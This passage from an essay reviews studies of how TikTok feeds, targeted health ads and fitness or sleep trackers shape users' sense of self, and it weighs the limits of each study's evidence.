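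Even an exact count of the people who stay on a profiled feed would be hard to interpret, because they may like it, may never have heard of the alternative, or may be using an app that keeps switching them back. The Dutch ruling offers a way to separate these reasons. Since January 2026, Facebook users in the Netherlands have been able to choose a feed without profiling and keep it, while users in Belgium have not. If a much larger share of Dutch users now avoid profiling, the old design kept people from avoiding it. If the shares are similar, most people either prefer the profiled feed or don't care enough to change it.

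## What users of feeds and trackers report

Suppose Ines tells an interviewer, "The app knew I was anxious before I did." Her remark is good evidence of something we couldn't learn from her viewing log, that she now thinks of herself as anxious and gives the app some of the credit. But it is weak evidence that the app changed her, because she may have been growing more anxious anyway, or her sister may have told her the same thing a week earlier.

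Interviews, surveys and case reports can show how people interpret a system, but not what those people would have been like without it. They are still useful because people who talk freely bring up reactions that nobody expected, while experiments measure only what researchers thought to ask about. A few interviews can establish that a reaction exists, though not how common it is.

### Many sides of one person

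For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students from three Californian colleges in early 2021. Most thought TikTok's main feed had inferred who they were from what they watched, and many liked it best when it reflected several sides of them at once. A 19-year-old who loved theatre, pets and horse videos was pleased that the feed mixed all three. Instagram's Explore page kept showing her Disney posts, reflecting a phase she had gone through at 16. She was sick of them and used the page less and less.

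Her complaint about Instagram is close to the critics' charge of flattening, but she praised TikTok for avoiding this. She could also easily tell that Instagram was wrong about her, so she had an idea of herself to check the feed against. Her satisfaction with TikTok is weaker evidence, since she couldn't know what interests she would have developed without it.

Another student came closer to describing a change in how she saw herself. She was Mexican but had found Spanish very hard to learn. TikTok showed her videos by "no sabo kids", a nickname for people with a similar background who don't speak the language, and she enjoyed seeing how many of them loved being Mexican anyway. She already knew that she was Mexican and that her Spanish was poor, but the videos may have made the two easier to reconcile, which would mean her idea of what a Mexican person could be had broadened. But she didn't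 say what she had believed before, so the videos may only have confirmed it.

A few students thought the feed was right about them but wished it weren't, because it reflected interests they considered unhealthy, such as snack food. Another student, who was white, noticed that she was seeing mostly white creators and began deliberately liking videos by Black creators to train the feed to suit the person she wanted to be. If the feed later seemed to reflect her, that would be partly because of this effort.

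Lee and colleagues also found that students who saw themselves as complex often took a simpler view of the people in their feeds. One described creators as vessels for content who could have "anybody's face". This remark suggests that feeds may flatten how people see others, whereas critics mostly worry about how people see themselves. The study did not compare feeds with older media, and television viewers may think of minor actors in much the same way.

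All 24 participants were active users who took part for course credit, so the study left out anyone who had quit TikTok because the feed didn't reflect who they were. The interviewers also asked participants to describe the algorithm as if it were a person, which may have encouraged them to talk about it as something that knew them.

Some of the same researchers published a later study, *Not Just 'For You'* (Cullen, Lee and colleagues, 2025). According to a review, *TikTok Affordances as Identity Infrastructure for Generation Z* (Aulia R, Riani and Prasetyo, 2026), users in that study felt "seen" when videos matched them, and the videos prompted some to refine their idea of themselves. That is a change in how those users saw themselves as well as recognition, but the evidence for what prompted it is still their own judgement.

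### Feeds that seem to leave people out

Other users believe TikTok hides people like them. Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 Americans about how they thought the feed worked. Participants believed it suppressed content connected with marginalised groups, including people of colour, disabled people, LGBTQ people, and people whose bodies or incomes didn't fit an ideal. Karizat and colleagues call this belief the "identity strainer theory" because users imagine the algorithm straining out some identities. Participants changed how they used the app to resist the suppression and to make the feed match how they saw themselves.

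Interviews can't establish whether these users were right. A woman may see few creators like herself because of suppression, her own viewing habits, or a shortage of such videos. Researchers could investigate with scripted accounts, like the ones that tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button. But even a mistaken belief in suppression could affect how she sees herself if she takes the missing videos as a message that people like her don't matter. That message would be an implied social label about a whole group, inferred from what the app left out.

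*We're not all construction workers* (Lutz and Aragon, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59. Many had worked to build feeds that affirmed their identity, but stereotypes, violence and assumptions about their language kept appearing in them. The researchers call this "algorithmic compression". The title suggests that a feed can simplify a group without its members accepting the simplified version.

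People who make videos may find it harder to ignore the stereotypes. According to *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, a study of Black femme creators, platforms put them into narrow, controlling narratives about who Black women are. If videos that fit a stereotype reach more people, a creator has a reason to conform to it. That would first change how she presents herself, and would change how she sees herself only if she came to believe the stereotype described her.

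*‘Filtered Out’ but Not Forgotten* (Parfaite, 2024), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, studied Black TikTok users who valued the algorithm for showing them Black creators but also thought it was biased. In a survey, people who considered race more central to their identity tended to find the algorithm both responsive and insensitive. The two opinions are compatible, since a feed can show someone many creators she enjoys along with stereotypes that offend her. Parfaite calls the resulting mix of feelings and behaviour "algorithmic dissonance".

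Some of these users tried to influence the feed in subtle ways. Others tested it to learn about its biases or watched for harm. Such wariness is far from the unquestioning identification that Marcuse called mimesis.

The survey result could mean that people who think about race a great deal notice more of what a feed does with it. It could also mean that years of a feed full of videos about race made race more central to how they see themselves, which would be an important effect on self-conception. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow people from before they joined TikTok.

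### Teenagers who were not worried

In *For Me or Not for Me?* (2024), Seberger, Razi and McDonald interviewed 15 people aged 13 to 17 about personalised content. The teenagers were so used to seeing themselves accurately reflected that an occasional mistake surprised them, and they scrolled past it. One who saw something about an unfamiliar show attributed it to having interacted with something earlier "without actually realizing". Nora McDonald wrote in The Conversation that, by the teenagers' own account, the feeds neither made them more reflective nor challenged their sense of self.

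It is partly reassuring that the teenagers rejected videos that didn't fit their idea of themselves, including some "nasty" or extremely masculine ones, rather than concluding that they were secretly that sort of person. To do that, they needed an idea of themselves that at least occasionally differed from what the feed showed them.

McDonald argues that teenagers are wrong to think they can scroll past the risks, citing evidence that social media can distort their self-image, particularly about their appearance. But a girl who feels worse about her body after an hour of watching models may be comparing herself with them, which doesn't require believing that the feed describes her. She could suffer this harm even if she is right that she ignores the feed's mistakes about who she is.

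Marcuse would have expected contented answers from people who had absorbed the feed's picture of them. A boy's feed will seem accurate to him whether it has followed his interests or his interests have followed it for three years, and he would notice only the occasional video that didn't fit. The interviews therefore can't show whether a boy's sense of self is secure or came largely from his phone. But Marcuse's followers can't count his contentment as evidence for their view, because they would hardly have given up the theory if he had been upset.

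A better test would be to show teenagers the feed of a stranger their age and tell them it was their own. If they found it almost as accurate as their real one, they would be accepting whatever description an app offered. If they rejected it, they would be judging it by a standard of their own. To learn where that standard came from, researchers would ideally have asked the teenagers to describe themselves before installing the app.

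### Ads that suggest a diagnosis

Someone who sees an ad for depression treatment may begin to wonder if she is depressed. Schoenebeck, Goray and Gunal (2025), in *Algorithmic Self-Diagnosis from Targeted Ads*, point out that this reverses the usual order of online self-diagnosis. People normally start with a symptom and search for its cause, but these people treat the ad itself as the symptom.

In early 2023, the researchers asked 1,003 American adults how comfortable they were with websites targeting them with ads on various topics. Each person rated ten topics chosen at random from a list that included infertility treatment, divorce lawyers and can openers. When someone said a topic made them uncomfortable, the researchers asked why. They also spent a year reading what people wrote about such ads on social media.

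The self-diagnostic reactions concerned physical health, mental health, fertility and relationships. One person said that infertility ads "would make me think something was wrong with me physically". Ads for burial services made people feel old or worry that they would die soon. Some thought a divorce ad would mean their partner had been looking for a lawyer. Ads related to alcohol, drugs and gambling produced no such reactions, perhaps because heavy users already know about their habit. This fits Bem's theory that outside evidence matters most when a person's own signals are weak, as they may be for fertility.

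People reached these conclusions in two ways. Some thought a company had detected something about them, such as the person who worried that Google had "picked up infertility before I know". Others reasoned from how often they saw the ads. Anxiety ads made one person feel that anxiety was "very prevalent and maybe I suffer from that too". The first inference depends on believing the ad is targeted, as in the experiments by Summers and colleagues. The second could also come from seeing untargeted ads often, such as on billboards, so explaining why someone saw a particular ad would do little to prevent it. Schoenebeck and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of how either reaction works.

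The survey can't show how common self-diagnosis is, because the researchers didn't report how many people mentioned it. Many participants were also predicting how they would react to an ad they hadn't seen. The researchers asked only people who were uncomfortable for their reasons, so someone who would welcome an ad for therapy couldn't explain why. Participants may also have had more reason than most people to think about their health, since 83 percent reported at least one disability.

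The online posts are even harder to interpret. Someone who asks, "What does YouTube know that I don't?!" after seeing an infertility ad may be frightened or joking. Even if she is frightened, she has only begun to wonder whether she is infertile and doesn't yet believe it.

### When recognition helps

Schoenebeck and colleagues also describe research in which self-diagnosis helped. Some autistic people and people with ADHD recognised themselves in what others wrote or filmed, which led them to seek a formal diagnosis. Others valued the explanation even without a formal diagnosis, because doctors had dismissed them or they had no access to a specialist.

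Aulia R and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Lagerkvist and Foka that found similar "aha moments", in which videos about ADHD gave people an explanation for experiences they had long misunderstood. They may have known for years that they lost things and missed deadlines, and thought they were lazy. If they came to think "I have ADHD" instead, they changed a belief about who they were. But the study also found that some people came away less sure of themselves.

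An "aha moment" about having ADHD can feel just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong, because nearly everyone sometimes does things associated with ADHD, such as losing their keys. In 2025, Vasileia Karasavva and other psychologists reported that fewer than half of the claims about symptoms in the 100 most popular TikTok videos tagged #ADHD matched the standard diagnostic manual. They also surveyed 843 students and found that the more often students watched such videos, the more common they thought ADHD was.

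Watching the videos may have led the students to overestimate how common ADHD is, much as frequent anxiety ads did for one of Schoenebeck and colleagues' participants. But students who already had many friends with ADHD might also watch more of the videos. The survey didn't test whether the videos changed what students believed about themselves. A clinical assessment could show whether the label fitted a particular student, but not whether she would have thought of it without TikTok.

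### A tracker owner's best day

Karapanos, Gouveia and colleagues (2016), in *Wellbeing in the Making*, surveyed 133 Americans who had owned a Fitbit, a Jawbone Up or a Nike FuelBand for an average of eight months. Each described a memorable experience with the device and rated statements about how they had felt during it. The table gives some of these statements and the average rating for each group of three.

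| Feeling | One of the statements | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical thriving | "my body was getting just what it needed" | 4.17 |
| Competence | "very capable in what I did" | 4.08 |
| Autonomy | "my choices expressed my 'true self'" | 4.03 |
| Self-esteem | "quite satisfied with who I am" | 3.79 |
| Meaning | "becoming who I really am" | 3.43 |
| Luxury | "I had nice things and possessions" | 2.53 |

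Karapanos and colleagues conclude that trackers can boost self-esteem and bring people closer to their ideal selves. One owner reported seeing "a completely different person" in the mirror after six months, and credited the FuelBand. But the researchers asked owners specifically for an "outstanding positive experience", which made high ratings likely, so the order of the feelings is more informative than their level. Even in these experiences, owners felt healthy and capable more strongly than they felt they were becoming who they really were.

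One mother's story shows how hard it can be to tell autonomy from value capture. While watching her daughter swim, she felt guilty about sitting still until she realised she could walk around the pool. Fifteen laps made 1,000 steps, and she planned to do this all summer and then join her daughter in the water. Karapanos and colleagues read this as autonomy, because she had found her own way to be active. Nguyen might ask whether she would have felt guilty without the step count. She still wanted to swim, though, unlike Ines, who turned down a swim because it added no steps.

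The clearest changes in how people saw themselves were among the 29 owners who hadn't set out to track themselves. Most had received the device as a gift. Several were dismayed by their first readings. "I've always thought I was in perfect shape but boy was I wrong," one wrote. Another, who was slim, suddenly felt fat. Some of these owners became more active, while others thought less of themselves and gradually stopped using the tracker. The 104 people who had bought one for a purpose generally knew what to expect.

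An owner who revises her opinion after a low reading may still be using her own judgement, since the reading may be accurate and she may have had little evidence before. It would be more worrying if she later couldn't judge her activity without the device, but owners in the survey as a whole tended to check their data less over time. The average frequency fell from 3.8 to 2.7 on a five-point scale. Those who had bought a tracker for a purpose wore it almost as often as before, while the others wore theirs less. Some owners said they had learned how active they were and no longer needed to look. Others had decided that "numbers are just numbers".

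These accounts favour the defenders of tracking, but the sample is skewed in their favour. Only 177 of the 348 people who began the survey finished it, and the researchers discarded 44 of their responses as vague or duplicate. Most respondents still wore their trackers, whereas research cited by Karapanos and colleagues shows that over a third of owners abandon theirs within six months.

### A goal they missed

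Hancı, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mindset on Self-Tracking Experience*, asked 290 tracker users about a recent goal they had failed to reach. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, as Karapanos and colleagues had done. The answers were much more negative than those about outstanding experiences. One user wrote, "I feel like I am a loser," and another felt worthless.

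Hancı and colleagues wanted to know who reacts this way. Psychologists say that people have a "fixed mindset" if they think abilities can't change much, and a "growth mindset" if they think effort can improve them. The researchers adapted a mindset questionnaire to ask whether people could change their behaviour with a tracker, then compared the answers of the 50 highest and 50 lowest scorers.

People with a growth mindset were three times as likely to be kind to themselves about the missed goal. People with a fixed mindset were twice as likely to judge themselves harshly, and twice as likely to treat the failure as a lasting fact about who they were, going from "I missed my goal" to "I am a failure". If trackers often have this effect, a false step count could do harm that lasts well beyond a day. The experiment by Zahrt and colleagues found lower self-esteem among people who saw deflated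 counts.

But people who are hard on themselves probably react harshly to any failure, with or without a tracker. Comparing only the most extreme scorers also exaggerates how much mindset matters for everyone else. The questionnaire worked poorly until the researchers removed two of its eight questions. Someone could also score low because she doubted that trackers worked, even if she believed people could change.

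Across the whole sample, people with more of a growth mindset had been tracking for longer. Hancı and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have persisted because setbacks upset them less, or that success with a tracker may have convinced them that change was possible. Everyone in the survey had chosen to use a tracker. People who wear one because a doctor or employer asked them to might blame themselves less for missing a goal they didn't choose.

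Hancı and colleagues also cite an earlier pedometer field study with a better comparison. People who could see their step counts criticised themselves more when they walked less, and treated walking more as a task, than people who couldn't. Etkin similarly found that visible counts made walking feel like work.

### Chasing a better sleep score

Some people become so worried about their sleep data that they seek treatment. In 2017, the psychologist Kelly Baron and colleagues described three such patients and named the problem "orthosomnia", a perfectionistic pursuit of ideal sleep. It isn't an official diagnosis. One man pressured himself each night to make his tracker show at least eight hours of sleep. Baron and colleagues warned that staying in bed longer to improve the numbers can worsen insomnia. Lower scores may then lead people to stay in bed even longer.

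Another patient spent a night in a sleep laboratory, where the recording showed that she had slept deeply. She asked why, in that case, her Fitbit showed that she was sleeping poorly. She had gone to the clinic because her sleep left her unrefreshed, so the Fitbit's data matched how she felt and the laboratory's didn't. She seems to have trusted the wristband over the reference method, but she may have been using it to defend her own judgement against a doctor rather than letting it overrule her.

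Three patients can't show how often this happens, or whether tracking started it. All three had sought help, and people with insomnia worried about their sleep long before wearable sensors existed. An experiment by Gavriloff and colleagues is better evidence that a score can make people with insomnia feel worse, because false readings affected how alert they felt.

In a 2017 study, Cheri Levinson and colleagues asked 105 people with diagnosed eating disorders about MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app. About three-quarters had used it, and 73 percent of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. In another 2017 study, Courtney Simpson and Suzanne Mazzeo surveyed 493 college students and found that those who used calorie or fitness trackers reported more eating disorder symptoms. Neither study could rule out that people already preoccupied with food had sought out the apps.

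In a 2021 trial, Samantha Hahn and colleagues randomly assigned 200 female students to use MyFitnessPal for about a month or not. They found no effect on the risk of an eating disorder, but they had excluded women already at high risk, for good ethical reasons. The app could still be dangerous to someone who is starting to judge herself by what she eats, and such a person needs protection even if the average effect is zero.

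### Thirty-seven studies of TikTok

The review by Aulia R and colleagues covers 37 studies of TikTok and identity among young people, published between 2021 and 2026. It includes the interviews by Lee, Cullen, Karizat, Lutz and their colleagues. Thirty-three of the studies are mainly qualitative and rely on users' own accounts. Two are quantitative and two conceptual, and none followed people over time.

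The reviewers judged that TikTok's features had mixed effects on identity in 27 of the studies, helped in nine, and limited people in only one. These counts are better evidence of what researchers write about than of what usually happens to users. Many of the studies concern groups with particular reasons to look for others like themselves, such as LGBTQ or neurodivergent people.

The reviewers coded 19 studies as describing a platform that shapes identity. They warn that this isn't a demonstrated effect, and conclude that the evidence that people feel recognised is stronger than the evidence that an algorithm reveals or determines who they are. Some of the coding is debatable. The 19 include *The Algorithmic Crystal*, although the students in that study described shaping the feed as well as seeing themselves in it.

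Feed users complain about being reduced to one interest or stereotype, while tracker owners are upset about falling short. The difference probably has something to do with targets. A teenager can blame a glitch for a video that doesn't fit him and scroll on, but when someone misses a goal she set, the obvious person to blame is herself. An ad for fertility treatment is more like a low step count, because a woman who doesn't know whether it applies to her can't easily dismiss it as a mistake.

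Users of both feeds and trackers seem to have changed their minds about themselves most when they had no settled view beforehand. Trackers shocked new owners who had never thought about how much they sat, but not those who had bought one to get fitter. The ADHD videos that affected people most described experiences they already had but couldn't explain. In the experiments by Summers and colleagues, an ad didn't make people feel outdoorsy if they had no interest in the outdoors. A description may therefore persuade people most when it fits what they have noticed about themselves and settles something they were unsure of.

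Most of these studies recruited people who were still using the app or device. People who have quit could say whether their interests widened after they deleted TikTok, or whether they can still tell without a score if they slept well. Researchers could then check whether they see themselves differently from current users, although the two groups may have differed to begin with.
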